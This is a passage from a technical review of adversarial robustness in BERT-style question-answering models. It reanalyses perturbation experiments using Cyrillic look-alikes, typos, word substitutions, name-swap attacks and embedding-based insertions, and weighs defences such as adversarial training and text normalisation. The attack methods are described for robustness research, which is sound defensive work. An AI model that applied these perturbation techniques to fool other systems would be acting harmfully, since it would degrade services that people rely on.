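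The reduction of 821 errors is large, and the unaltered answers seem the most likely cause. It could also have occurred because noisy training data sometimes improves a model in general, or because one of the clean-trained models was unusually poor. The evidence for a shortcut is weaker for BERT on SQuAD, where errors did not fall below the baseline.

### Combining three models by vote

Wu and colleagues also combined the models trained on unperturbed, half-perturbed and fully perturbed data into an ensemble. They split the three answers into words and kept each word that appeared at least twice. In one example, where the correct answer was *Orientalism*, the three ELMo models answered *Orientalism*, *behaviourism identities* and *The discourse of Orientalism*. Only *Orientalism* appears twice, so the ensemble answered correctly although two of its members did not.

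| Ensemble errors | Look-alikes | Words | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SQuAD | 2,509 | 3,329 | 2,500 |
| ELMo, SQuAD | 3,698 | 4,716 | 3,839 |
| BERT, TriviaQA | 3,935 | 4,982 | 5,080 |

On TriviaQA, the ensemble beat its best member by a wide margin for all three perturbations. On SQuAD, the ELMo ensemble was also the best setting for word substitution, but by only 14 errors, so Wu and colleagues are nearly right that the ensemble helped only on TriviaQA.

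The improvement on TriviaQA probably reflects better general accuracy more than robustness. The clean-trained model made 6,089 errors on the original passages and only 31 more on the paraphrased ones, yet the ensemble made 1,040 fewer errors than that model on the paraphrased passages. Most of that gain must therefore come from errors the clean-trained model would also make on clean text. An ensemble of three clean-trained models with different random seeds might do just as well, but Wu and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

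The poor results for BERT on SQuAD are odd. On paraphrased passages, the three ensemble members made 1,766, 1,951 and 1,966 errors, but the ensemble made 2,500. When two members answer correctly, their words should outvote the third's, so the ensemble should fail only where at least two members fail. The members made 5,683 errors in total, which allows for 2,500 such failures only if all three were wrong on at most 683 questions. Three models with the same starting point and similar training would normally share far more errors than that.

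More plausibly, splitting and rejoining the answers damaged some correct ones. For example, if the software turned *1,304* into *1 , 304*, the answer would fail exact match. The SQuAD figures are therefore weak evidence against voting in general. Returning any complete answer that two models produce would be simpler and would avoid the problem.

### Which differences are statistically significant

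Wu and colleagues write that they saw no statistically significant results for word substitution and paraphrases, but they don't name a test. Formulas from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, allow a rough check. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ on separate samples of n questions, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

For word substitution with BERT on SQuAD, the standard error is 0.62 percentage points, or about 65 errors, so the improvement of 40 errors is less than one standard error. The 95% confidence interval for the recovered share is about −7% to 13%, ignoring the uncertainty in the excess errors. For look-alikes, the same calculation gives 89% to 100%.

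Training on paraphrases, by contrast, led to 200 more errors. The standard error is about 55 errors, so the increase is 3.6 standard errors. By this measure it is significant, since the usual threshold is 1.96.

The formula is too cautious here because both models answered the same questions. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe McNemar's test as the standard choice for such paired data. If b is the number of questions that only the first model got right and c the number that only the second got right, the test statistic is

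χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Questions that both models got right or both got wrong don't enter the formula, because they don't show which model is better.

The published totals give b − c but not b + c, which requires the individual predictions. They do set a limit, however. The number of disagreements cannot exceed the two models' combined errors, and it reaches that number only if they never fail on the same question. For paraphrases on SQuAD, χ² is therefore at least 200² / (1,766 + 1,966), or 10.7. The same calculation works for the other comparisons between clean training and full perturbation:

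| Comparison | Change in errors after training | Minimum χ² |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, SQuAD, words | −40 | 0.3 |
| BERT, SQuAD, paraphrases | +200 | 10.7 |
| ELMo, SQuAD, words | −207 | 4.3 |
| ELMo, SQuAD, paraphrases | −81 | 0.9 |
| BERT, TriviaQA, words | +315 | 7.4 |
| BERT, TriviaQA, paraphrases | −113 | 1.1 |

Three of the six differences, two of them increases in errors, pass the threshold however much the models' errors overlap, so the claim that none was significant cannot be right under this test. The other three could also be significant if the models rarely disagreed. The difference of 40 errors on word substitution would be significant only if the models disagreed on no more than 416 questions, or 4%.

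Such a low rate of disagreement is unlikely. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT models on seven classification tasks. Two runs that started from the same pre-trained model and differed only in the fine-tuning seed disagreed on 3% to 9% of examples in six tasks and on 26% in the other. Models that are trained on different passages and must find an exact span should disagree more often.

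According to a formula in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an experiment of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.9 percentage points, or 91 errors, if the disagreement were 10%. It would usually miss a difference of 40 errors. The data rule out a large benefit from training on word substitutions, but not a small one.

Pairing makes the test more sensitive, but SQuAD has several questions per passage, which makes it less sensitive. If a paraphrase garbles the passage, several answers may go wrong together. Miller recommends a correction for this and names SQuAD among the datasets that need it. In three tests with real models, the correction multiplied the standard errors of individual scores by 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1. With 10% disagreement, the increase of 200 errors on paraphrases would be about six standard errors before correction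 and two after the largest of these corrections. The correction is probably smaller for a difference between models, since a hard passage tends to be hard for both.

### What repeated runs would add

All these tests compare particular trained models, but a practitioner wants to know whether the training method works. The same method produces a different model each time because the order of the examples and some of the starting weights are random. Sellam and colleagues distinguish between testing a model and testing the method that produced it. To test the method, they recommend comparing several pairs of models, then resampling both the models and the test questions to get a confidence interval. Wu and colleagues report one count per setting and don't report how much it varies between runs.

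The size of this variation is uncertain. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found large differences between runs that varied only in their random seeds, especially on small datasets. SQuAD is large, so its results should vary less. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) again found significant variation on many standard language tasks.

Variation between runs may also be greater on perturbed text. Sellam and colleagues found that runs from the same pre-trained model agreed on 94% of examples in a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but on 88% of examples designed to defeat simple word-matching. A clean-trained model has similarly not been trained on look-alikes, so its error count on them may vary more than that of a model that has.

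Suppose, for illustration, that the standard deviation between runs were 60 errors. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of 85 errors from this source alone. The increase of 200 errors on paraphrases would be fairly convincing, but the reduction of 40 on words could easily be due to chance. Averaging five runs of each method would reduce the standard deviation of the difference from 85 to 38. The reduction of 2,172 errors on look-alikes is too large for any plausible variation between runs to explain.

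For paraphrases, the increase in errors doesn't depend on one bad run, because the models trained on half, full and both made similar numbers of errors (1,951, 1,966 and 1,951). However, all three are compared with the same clean-trained model, so if that model happened to be unusually good, all three increases are too large.

### Conditions left untested

Testing the paraphrase-trained models on clean passages would help explain their extra errors. If they made about 1,930 errors there too, the extra round of training would have made them worse in general, whereas about 1,730 would mean the problem was specific to paraphrased text. Wu and colleagues report no clean-text scores for any model trained on perturbed passages, so the cause is unknown.

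The missing scores also affect whether adversarial training is worth using. Every test passage was perturbed, but most passages in a real collection are not. Training on look-alikes cut the error rate on perturbed passages by 20.5 percentage points. If it also raised the error rate on clean passages by one point, it would reduce total errors only in a collection where more than about 5% of passages were perturbed this heavily.

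The same software also generated the training and test perturbations, at the same rate. The 95% recovered share therefore applies to an attacker who uses the list of look-alikes the model trained on. Heigold and colleagues found that taggers did best when the training and test noise matched. Training on swapped characters improved their accuracy on scrambled words but slightly reduced it on randomly replaced characters.

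Wu and colleagues also did not test a model trained on one kind of perturbation against another, such as training on look-alikes and testing on word substitutions. Later work on a related task suggests that such transfer is limited. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) examined models that score texts, including those that search engines use to find relevant passages. Individual training methods often failed to help beyond a narrow set of attacks, and training on paraphrases generally helped little. Combining several methods, which Wu and colleagues did not try, gave much broader protection.

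## Typos and look-alike characters

Look-alike characters reduced BERT's accuracy more than word substitutions or paraphrases did, and adversarial training reversed nearly all of the loss. The drop is partly due to the tokenizer, which can split a word with one altered letter into several short units that carry little information about the word.

### How one letter changes the split

BERT's tokenizer splits a word by taking the longest vocabulary entry that matches its start, then doing the same with the rest. *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of *inspire*, which becomes *inspird* if someone hits the *d* key, just below *e*, by mistake.

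| Text | WordPiece units |
|---|---|
| *inspire* | inspire |
| *inspird* (typo) | ins + pi + rd |
| *inspirе* (the last letter is Cyrillic) | ins + pi + r + е |

The last row was calculated for this report. Vocabulary entries don't normally mix alphabets, so the tokenizer produces the same two pieces as for the typo, then makes the Latin *r* and the Cyrillic *е* separate pieces.

Some typos do much less damage than others. BERT's tokenizer splits *robustness* into *robust* and *ness*, and a third *s* at the end only adds another piece. When Sun and colleagues compared kinds of typo on a sentiment task, inserted characters did the least harm and mistyped characters, as in *0wn* for *own*, did the most.

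The Cyrillic example assumes that the letter is in BERT's vocabulary. If it isn't, the tokenizer replaces the whole word with a single "unknown" token, and the model cannot tell one such word from another. Li, Liu and colleagues write in *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) that look-alikes do become unknown tokens. Ács, Lévai and Kornai measured this on Erzya, a language written in Cyrillic, in *Evaluating Transferability of BERT Models on Uralic Languages* (2021). Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian versions of BERT turned 97.5% of the words into unknown tokens, while the English version turned 0.0%. The English version instead split the words, which averaged 7.3 letters, into an average of 7.2 pieces, almost one per letter.

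English BERT therefore turns ordinary Cyrillic letters, including the look-alikes of *a*, *c*, *e*, *o*, *p*, *x* and *y*, into rare one-letter pieces. The Erzya result doesn't cover the look-alikes of *i*, *j* and *s*, which belong to other Cyrillic alphabets, such as Ukrainian, Serbian and Macedonian. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (2022) reports that English BERT turns more than 10% of tokens into unknowns for many languages in non-Latin scripts, so some of the altered words in the experiment by Wu and colleagues may also have become unknown tokens. Anyone repeating the experiment can check by tokenizing the perturbed passages and counting the unknown tokens.

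### Harm from typos in questions

Sun and colleagues put one typo into each SQuAD question. They chose the word to misspell by its gradient, which measures how strongly a small change to the word's vector would affect the loss.

| Word with the typo | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4 | 88.2 |
| Least influential word | 41.8 | 67.6 |
| Random word | 35.6 | 60.5 |
| Most influential word | 23.6 | 45.9 |

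These figures are much worse than ordinary typing errors would cause, because the published procedure tries several typos in the chosen word and stops as soon as one changes the model's answer. The ranking of words by influence is still informative. On the sentiment task, a typo in the least influential word lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, but in question answering, where questions contain few unneeded words, it lowered F1 by 20.6 points.

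Ravichander and colleagues tested typos without searching for harmful ones. Their BERT model scored 84.66 F1 on the original questions. Artificial neighbouring-key typos lowered the score by 11.0 points, to 73.64, while having people retype the questions lowered it by 2.8 points, to 81.84.

Only 51.6% of the retyped questions differed from the originals, so the second figure equals about 5.5 points per altered question (calculated for this report). In another test, they took questions containing a commonly misspelled word and inserted a misspelling from Wikipedia's list, which lowered F1 by 6.1 points. A realistic estimate for a question with a typo is therefore a loss of five or six points, compared with nearly 28 for Sun and colleagues' random words.

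Corrupting all the nouns and adjectives in a question lowered the score by 11.7 points, and corrupting all the function words lowered it by 6.7. The second drop is surprisingly large for words like *the* and *and*. However, Ravichander and colleagues also counted pronouns as function words, and if these included *who* and *what*, the typos would have hidden what kind of answer was needed.

The tokenizer seems to be only part of the explanation. ELMo builds its word vectors from characters, yet the BiDAF model that uses it lost 11.6 points on the artificial typos, slightly more than BERT. RoBERTa splits text into fragments, as BERT does, and has much the same design, but it had more thorough pre-training and lost only 7.5 points. Better pre-training therefore probably reduces some of the damage.

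Typos in the passage also lower accuracy. *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes *AdvRACE*, a robustness test that uses multiple-choice reading exams, so the model picks an option instead of a span of text. The researchers swapped adjacent letters inside words, as in *pakring* for *parking*. Although the swaps affected only 7.1% of words, BERT's accuracy fell from 68.5% to 48.8%. People correctly answered 94% of a sample of 50 altered questions.

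In the same study, replacing words lowered BERT's accuracy by 4.3 points and paraphrasing lowered it by 9.1, so character changes again did the most harm. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because Si and colleagues swapped letters in the words a model needs to match the passage with the question and options. These were important words from the question and passage words that also appeared in the question or options. They also chose the word replacements to fool RoBERTa rather than BERT.

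### Training on typos and repairing questions

Ravichander and colleagues tried two remedies. For adversarial training, they added errors to the roughly 90,000 SQuAD training questions and retrained BERT on the clean and noisy versions together. For query repair, they left the model unchanged and used software to replace any question word missing from the passage with the most similarly spelled word in it, provided the two were close enough. In the force passage, this could turn *hest* back into *heat*.

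| BERT's F1 | Original questions | Artificial typos | Retyped by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 84.66 | 74.43 | 81.84 |
| Trained on typos | 83.89 | 78.83 | 82.22 |
| Trained on speech-recognition errors | 83.41 | 76.65 | 82.43 |
| Trained on typos, speech and translation errors | 80.64 | 77.63 | 78.55 |
| Nouns and adjectives repaired | 84.77 | 74.34 | 82.60 |
| Names repaired | 84.78 | 75.31 | 82.22 |

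The paper gives two scores for the untreated model on artificial typos, 74.43 here and 73.64 in the main results, and doesn't explain the difference.

Converting the exact-match scores to errors gives recovered shares comparable with those for look-alikes. Training on typos removed 67 of the 132 excess errors on artificial typos (51%) and 13 of the 43 on retyped questions (30%). The second gain is only 13 questions out of 1,190, and training on speech-recognition errors beat training on typos by only six questions. Training therefore seems to have helped a little with human typos, and the kind of noise seems to have hardly mattered. However, adding every kind of noise at once made the model worse on retyped questions than no training on noise.

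Repairing nouns and adjectives corrected as many retyped questions as typo training did, with no loss on the originals, but it did not improve F1 on the artificial typos. Ravichander and colleagues also mention that an ordinary spellchecker raised F1 on typed questions by 1.41 points. If that gain was measured from the retyped set, as the context suggests, the spellchecker recovered half of the lost F1, while typo training recovered 13%.

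Si and colleagues tested adversarial training against letter swaps only on RoBERTa. They added perturbed copies of a quarter of the training examples to the original data. Accuracy on text with swapped letters rose from 69.4% to 74.1%, closing a third of the gap to the clean-text score of 83.7%. Accuracy on clean text fell to 81.5%. Training on all four of their attacks together raised the letter-swap score slightly further, to 75.4%.

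### Why training recovers so much from look-alikes

Training on typos thus recovered between a third and a half of the loss, and training on look-alikes recovered 95%. The 95% recovery has at least three plausible explanations, with very different implications for anyone who wants to rely on it.

The most favourable explanation is that BERT learns which letter each look-alike replaces. A typo can turn *e* into *w*, *r* or *d*, or drop it, but the look-alike of *e* is nearly always the same character. The mapping is less simple in WordPiece units. Five of the seven letters in *inspire* have Cyrillic look-alikes, so the word has 32 possible spellings, and BERT would have to learn to put such words back together from pieces.

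BERT seems able to learn to read words that its tokenizer breaks into many pieces. Ács and colleagues fine-tuned English BERT to identify grammatical features of Hungarian words, which its tokenizer splits into 5.6 pieces on average. With 2,000 training examples per task, it did about as well as a multilingual BERT. This task is easier than question answering, but the model had far less training data than SQuAD provides. BERT could learn to read look-alike characters in the same way only if the tokenizer turns them into rare pieces, because it cannot decode a word that the tokenizer has replaced with an unknown token.

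BERT might also learn to rely on the words that remain intact, and there is some evidence that noisy training has this effect. When Ravichander and colleagues deleted all the function words from the questions, BERT trained on speech-recognition errors scored 76.1 F1, against 67.8 for the model trained on clean data. When they deleted all the nouns and adjectives, the scores were 68.6 and 66.0. However, relying on intact words is unlikely to account for most of a 95% recovery, because look-alikes at a rate of 25% leave few long words intact and therefore little context. Word substitution leaves three-quarters of the words unchanged, yet training recovered almost nothing there, though misleading words may be harder to ignore than unreadable ones.

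The least favourable possibility is that the model uses the shortcut already mentioned and looks for the unaltered answer. In a passage of 120 five-letter words where every letter has a look-alike, a replacement rate of 25% would leave about 28 words intact by chance, including about seven pairs of neighbouring words and one or two runs of three. A one-word answer would then be one of about 30 candidates instead of 120, and a three-word answer would be one of two or three. The model could use the question only to choose among these candidates. It may need little of the question to do so, since clean-trained BERT reached 66.0 F1 on questions with no nouns or adjectives.

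The shortcut would explain why some models beat the clean baseline on corrupted passages, as BERT did on TriviaQA (5,880 errors against 6,089). But BERT models trained on paraphrases also beat that baseline, with 5,924 to 6,081 errors, and character-level damage can't have helped them. Perhaps varied training data improves results on TriviaQA. ELMo's result on SQuAD is harder to explain that way, since it made up to 821 fewer errors than its baseline after training on look-alikes, but only 76 fewer after training on paraphrases.

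The role of the untouched answer is still an inference. Si and colleagues show how a control can expose such a shortcut. One of their attacks inserts sentences that combine a reworded question with a wrong option. Training on this attack raised RoBERTa's accuracy under it from 62.3% to 88.0%, above its score on clean text. They then inserted a sentence combining the real question with the *correct* option, which should make the task easier. The model trained on clean text scored 95.8%, but the adversarially trained one scored only 19.7%, apparently because it had learned to reject whichever option the inserted sentence supported.

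Researchers could run a similar control for look-alike characters on an existing model, with only the test passages changed. They would score the position of the chosen span rather than its text.

| Test passage | Expected if the model decodes look-alikes | Expected if it looks for clean text |
|---|---|---|
| Answer perturbed like the rest | Slightly more errors | Many more errors |
| Answer perturbed, decoy left clean | Slightly more errors | Many more errors, often on the decoy |
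| Answer left clean, question deleted | Few correct answers | Many correct answers |

The decoy should have the same length and type as the answer. If the answer is a date, for example, the decoy should be another date. Otherwise the model may reject the decoy because of its length or type. The test without a question also needs a comparison with a model trained on clean data and tested on clean passages, because models often do better than chance without seeing the question. RoBERTa answered 39.8% of Si and colleagues' exam questions correctly from the options alone, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

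BERT probably recovered on SQuAD mainly by learning the character substitutions, since they are so regular and its errors never fell below the clean baseline. The shortcut could still account for a sizeable part of the recovery. Until someone runs the control, 95% is best treated as an upper estimate of how well BERT learns to read look-alikes. Anyone training a new model can avoid the problem by perturbing the answers at the same rate as the rest of the passage.

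### Correcting the text before it reaches the model

Mapping every look-alike character back to its ordinary letter would remove all the excess errors, rather than 95% of them, without retraining. Replacing characters one for one also leaves every character's position unchanged, so the system can still copy the answer from the original document.

Many systems normalise text with NFKC, a standard Unicode procedure that turns styled characters, such as circled letters, into plain ones. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 language models that differ only in their tokenizers and tested them on altered text. Styled characters lowered accuracy by an average of 53% relative to clean text, but by only 11% for the model whose tokenizer applies NFKC. NFKC does not help with Cyrillic look-alikes, because it does not convert Cyrillic *а* to Latin *a*. It also turns ² into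 2, so 10² in a passage would become 102. Replacing only the foreign letters inside Latin words avoids both problems.

A fixed list of look-alikes will miss characters that an attacker finds elsewhere. *BERT-Defense* (2021) avoids the need for a list by drawing 30,000 Unicode characters and comparing their pixels with those of the 26 letters and ten digits. If S is the share of matching pixels, the cost of replacing a character with a letter is

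cost = max(0, min(1, 3 × (0.8 − S)))

The method applies no penalty for replacing a character with a letter if the two share at least 80% of their pixels, and the full penalty if they share less than about 47%. It can therefore handle new look-alikes, whereas training on a list exposes a model only to the characters on that list.

Spellcheckers are less dependable for this purpose. According to *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026), look-alike errors pass dictionary checks, but Li and colleagues write that word checkers catch them easily. The difference may be due to language, since Uzbek uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, while no word in an English dictionary should contain a Cyrillic letter.

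Typos can't be reversed exactly. *Kaw* could be *law*, *saw* or *jaw*, and a dictionary alone isn't enough to choose between them. The passage often makes the intended word clear, which is why the repair method of Ravichander and colleagues worked on retyped questions. But the method requires the system to already have the passage, so it can't help a search engine find one. The intended word must also occur in the passage, and it may not, because SQuAD's question writers were encouraged to use their own words. Ordinary spellcheckers have a different problem, which is that they may "correct" names and technical terms into common words.

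On present evidence, normalisation is a better first step than adversarial training for look-alike characters, and a spellchecker protects against the typos people make at least as well as training does. Training is still useful for errors that correction misses, but Ravichander and colleagues did not report a test of training and correction together.

### Newer tokenizers and pixel-based encoders

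Another approach is to change the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. In Altıntaş and colleagues' comparison, a mixture of typos, look-alikes, scanning errors and spacing errors in English lowered accuracy by 10% to 19%, depending on the tokenizer. Multilingual BERT's WordPiece tokenizer had one of the largest drops, at 18%. The drop was 14% with a tokenizer that splits text into bytes, the units in which computers store characters. The gap was wider on spelling and grammar errors, which lowered accuracy by 11% with WordPiece and 4% with bytes. The main English set has only 40 base questions, each in several altered versions, so small differences between tokenizers mean little.

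When Altıntaş and colleagues increased the size of one model from 300 million to 7 billion parameters, the average performance loss across all kinds of alteration fell only from 26% to 22%. Resistance to typos and similar noise was one of the few things that improved.

Pixel-based encoders process an image of the text instead of tokenizing it. Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, fine-tuned one, PIXEL, and compared it with BERT on two classification tasks. At a typo rate of 40%, BERT lost 20.4% of its clean accuracy in judging sentiment and 23.7% in judging whether one sentence follows from another, while PIXEL lost 3.5% and 7.2%. The typos broke words into more pieces, which made BERT's input about 30% longer, but they barely changed the length of PIXEL's input. Look-alike characters should affect a pixel-based model even less, since a Cyrillic *а* that looks identical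 to a Latin *a* on screen produces the same image.

PIXEL's advantage comes with lower accuracy on clean text and less reliable training. BERT trained successfully in all ten runs at each of six learning rates, while PIXEL succeeded in at most nine of ten runs at any rate and in none at the highest and lowest rates. PIXEL therefore makes sense mainly for very noisy text. Tang and colleagues did not test whether its advantage carries over to selecting an answer span.

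## Word substitutions

Training on passages with substituted words recovered only 3% of the performance BERT lost on SQuAD, compared with 95% for look-alike characters. This is probably in part because each look-alike stands for a single letter and almost never occurs in ordinary English text, while a substituted word is an ordinary word that could have replaced any of several others or could be the original. Another reason is that some substitutions remove information the question depends on, which training can't restore.

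### Why training recovers so little

Some of the GloVe substitutes that Wu, Arendt and Volkova used give little clue to the original word. A person reading about physics might guess that *troops* means *forces*, but *insects* hardly suggests *microscopic*. If the question asks about microscopic forces, the passage no longer contains the word that shows where to look.

BERT lost a net 14% of its correct answers after word substitution, and the annotators thought that 35% of the passages had changed meaning. If two-fifths of those changes removed clues needed to answer the question, they could account for the entire drop in accuracy, leaving nothing for adversarial training to recover.

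BERT may also have learned most of the useful substitutions in pre-training, since predicting hidden words should have taught it which words can replace each other. If an answer depends on three words in the passage and a quarter of the words are replaced, there is a 58% chance that at least one of the three changes. Yet BERT lost far fewer than 58% of its correct answers. Either its answers depend on fewer than three words, or it handles most substitutions without adversarial training, which leaves mainly the hard cases for that training to improve.

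Word substitutions are harder to handle when nothing shows that a word is a substitute. A Cyrillic *е* inside an English word is almost certainly a disguised *e*, but *troops* may be the original word. Suppose *troops* and *forces* are equally common in the original passages. After substitution, *troops* keeps 75 of every 100 original occurrences and gains 25 from *forces*, so a quarter of its occurrences stand for *forces*. If *forces* were three times as common, half of them would. BERT has to decide from the context, which also contains substitutes.

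A third possible cause is that random substitutions are only partly predictable. Wu and colleagues chose the positions at random but replaced each word with its nearest neighbour, so *forces* always has the same substitute. These fixed replacements form a code with tens of thousands of entries instead of a few dozen. A word that occurs eight times in the training passages would be swapped only about twice, and the test passages contain words that the training passages lack. Two words can also share a nearest neighbour, in which case the substitute alone does not identify the original word.

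Placing a marker next to every substituted word in both training and testing could help separate these causes. If adversarial training then recovered much more of the lost performance, the main problem would be that BERT can't identify the unreliable words. If it still recovered almost nothing, lost clues would be the more likely cause.

Some separate evidence suggests that word replacement can spoil training data. In *Learning to Perturb Word Embeddings for Out-of-distribution QA*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2021) tested an existing method that hides 25% of the words and has BERT fill the gaps. Adding 426,266 such examples to SQuAD's training data lowered BERT-base's F1 score from 88.6 to 86.5 on clean SQuAD and from 59.8 to 54.5 on biomedical questions. Lee and colleagues think the replacements changed the meaning and made some questions unanswerable. But the same method raised the SQuAD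 score of ELECTRA-small, a smaller encoder, from 84.9 to 85.8.

### Whether the substitutions were too mild

The 72% rise in errors, from 1,732 to 2,981, is hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' explanation that replacing 25% of the words was "not aggressive enough". Their explanation also doesn't fit the training results. If the substituted passages were nearly as good as clean ones, training on them should have done little harm, but it added 315 errors on TriviaQA.

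A study of a different task gives their explanation some support. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) tested models that label medical papers by type. When software replaced 30% of the eligible words with synonyms, the models trained for robustness did about as well as the ordinary one. At 50% and 100%, the models whose training included masking lost less accuracy than the ordinary model. A model trained only on adversarial examples did not do as well as those models.

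That result may not carry over to question answering. A paper's type usually shows in many places, so a classifier can miss several clues and still be right, whereas an answer in SQuAD often depends on one sentence. Replacing more words with GloVe neighbours would also destroy more clues, adding errors that are not recoverable. A higher substitution rate is worth testing only with substitutes that people have checked for meaning.

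### When a changed word should change the answer

Besides changing its answer when it shouldn't, a model can make the opposite mistake of keeping an answer after a changed word has made it wrong. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, call this undersensitivity. Their BERT model correctly answered "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?" with *San Mateo*, at a probability of 98%. When they replaced *Fort Caroline* with *Robert Oppenheimer*, it gave the same answer at 99%.

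They searched for such questions automatically. One version of the attack replaces a name with another of the same type, such as a place with a place. The other replaces a word with another of the same part of speech, such as *patronized* with *betrayed*. If a is the model's answer to the original input x, the attack succeeds when it finds an altered input x′ for which

P(a | x′) > P(a | x)

This is a strict test, since the model must become more confident in an answer that should have changed. In the largest searches, the software made up to six replacements in a row. At each step it tried up to 256 random candidates and kept the five most promising questions.

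The part-of-speech attack succeeded on up to 95% of questions, but when Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successful attacks, only 51 were well-formed questions that needed a different answer or had none. Another 24 were incoherent, such as "Who built the monks?", and 15 still had the original answer. Swapping names succeeded on 54.7% of questions, and 84 of the 100 inspected swaps were valid, which suggests that about 46% of questions had a valid name-swap attack (calculated for this report).

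These results are for BERT-large trained on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions. With a small search budget, the name attack succeeded on 34% of questions for this model and on 70% for one trained on SQuAD 1.1. Training on unanswerable questions therefore seems to help, though a model trained on SQuAD 1.1 cannot return "no answer".

BERT probably relies partly on the type of answer a question calls for. If a passage contains only one date, a model can answer a *when* question without using the rest of the passage. Wu and colleagues found that *when* and *how* questions were among the easiest on SQuAD regardless of the perturbation. In Welbl and colleagues' work, *what* questions, which indicate the answer type less clearly, made up 56% of the questions on which the attacks failed and 42% of those on which they succeeded. Relying on answer type could help a model withstand substitutions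 in the passage but also make it miss changes in the question.

#### Two defences

Welbl and colleagues trained the model to answer "no answer" to altered questions. The loss was

L_total = L(D) + λ L(D′)

where D is the original data, D′ contains the altered questions and λ was 0.25. In data augmentation, D′ contained questions with randomly chosen replacement names. In adversarial training, it contained questions that a small search had found to fool the current model. They kept updating D′ as the model changed.

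| BERT-large on SQuAD 2.0 | Attack success, same pool of names | Attack success, new names | F1, answerable questions | Accuracy, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 54.7% | 51.7% | 77.1 | 76.0% |
| Data augmentation | 18.9% | 20.7% | 72.2 | 80.7% |
| Adversarial training | 28.3% | 23.8% | 76.4 | 77.1% |

Both defences worked about as well when the attack used names that were not in the training pool, so the model had not just memorised the training names. On NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles, the success rate of attacks with new names fell from 36.2% to 17.5% with data augmentation and to 28.5% with adversarial training. These attacks still only swapped names, so the results don't show whether the defences work against changed verbs or adjectives.

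Training on random replacements protected the model more than training on replacements chosen to fool it. Welbl and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the attacks used in adversarial training. Data augmentation reduced performance more on answerable questions, where F1 fell by 4.9 points, so part of its success may come from the model predicting "no answer" more often. This is probably not the full explanation, because attack success fell by 36 points.

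Data augmentation also helped on tests that didn't involve altered questions. On AddSent, a 2017 test set that adds a misleading sentence to each passage, it raised F1 from 66.0 to 70.3. In another experiment, the training passages contained only one possible answer of the right type, while the test passages contained several. For questions with numerical answers, data augmentation raised F1 from 48.0 to 58.9. A model trained without this bias scored 80.5, so augmentation closed about a third of the gap.

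*Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) found no such benefit from a related method. The method trained BERT-base to make low-confidence predictions when the input was badly damaged, for example when its words were in random order or the question was missing. The model learned to do this for most kinds of damage, but training on one kind often didn't help with another. Its F1 score on AddSent was between 49.6 and 50.7, compared with 50.8 without the extra training. The altered questions of Welbl and colleagues were mostly fluent, which may be why training on them helped more.

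The two kinds of training can conflict. Welbl and colleagues trained BERT to detect when a changed word removes the answer, while Wu and colleagues trained it to give the original answer however the passage had changed. Training a model to keep its answer after a substitution has removed the support for it could therefore make undersensitivity worse. Running the name-swap attack on a model before and after such training would test this.

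### Perturbing vectors instead of words

Before BERT processes a word unit, it looks up a vector for it, called its embedding. Software can adjust these vectors gradually, like the pixels of an image. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension*, used this to generate training examples in several rounds:

1. They froze a trained model, sampled 5% of the training examples and inserted ten new vectors between two sentences of each passage. Each vector was a weighted average of the embeddings of up to 200 words, including words from the question and passage and their synonyms and antonyms.
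2. They adjusted the weights by gradient descent, for up to 200 steps, to draw the model's answer into the inserted text and lower the probability of the correct answer. Another term in the loss made the inserted text either similar or dissimilar to the question and the answer sentence, for variety.
3. They turned each vector into a word by choosing the one with the largest weight. The results were nonsense, such as "exactly player maybe are burnt tend think exactly off best burnt".
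4. They inserted these words into the passages, added the new examples to the training data and retrained the model. They then repeated the process with the retrained model, for up to five rounds.

The method uses vectors to search for an attack but trains on words. It adds text to the passage without changing the original words. For BERT-base, the average F1 on five test sets with misleading text rose from 59.0 to 73.0, while the score on clean SQuAD fell from 88.4 to 87.9. The improvement was much larger on a test set of added word lists (47.8 to 83.5) than on AddSent's grammatical sentences (49.9 to 57.2), presumably because the word lists were more like the training examples.

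None of the five test sets contains typos, word substitutions or paraphrases, so the gains may not extend to them. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* found that training on inserted content was the clearest way to make models resist it, but typically transferred less to attacks that swap words. Training on perturbed vectors did not reliably protect models from inserted content.

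#### Averaging a word's neighbours

Xu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering*, came closer to word substitution. Their method, ESC, picks about 10% of the words at random and replaces each one's embedding with the average of its nearest neighbours' embeddings. Sets of about four neighbours worked best. BERT processes the original and altered inputs side by side, and the loss is

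L = L_span + λ × (average over k layers of ‖C − C′‖²)

Here L_span is the usual loss for finding the answer in the original text. C and C′ are the outputs of a layer's self-attention for the original and altered inputs. Self-attention combines information from different words. The second term trains BERT to represent the two inputs similarly, but the loss doesn't require BERT to find the answer in the altered input.

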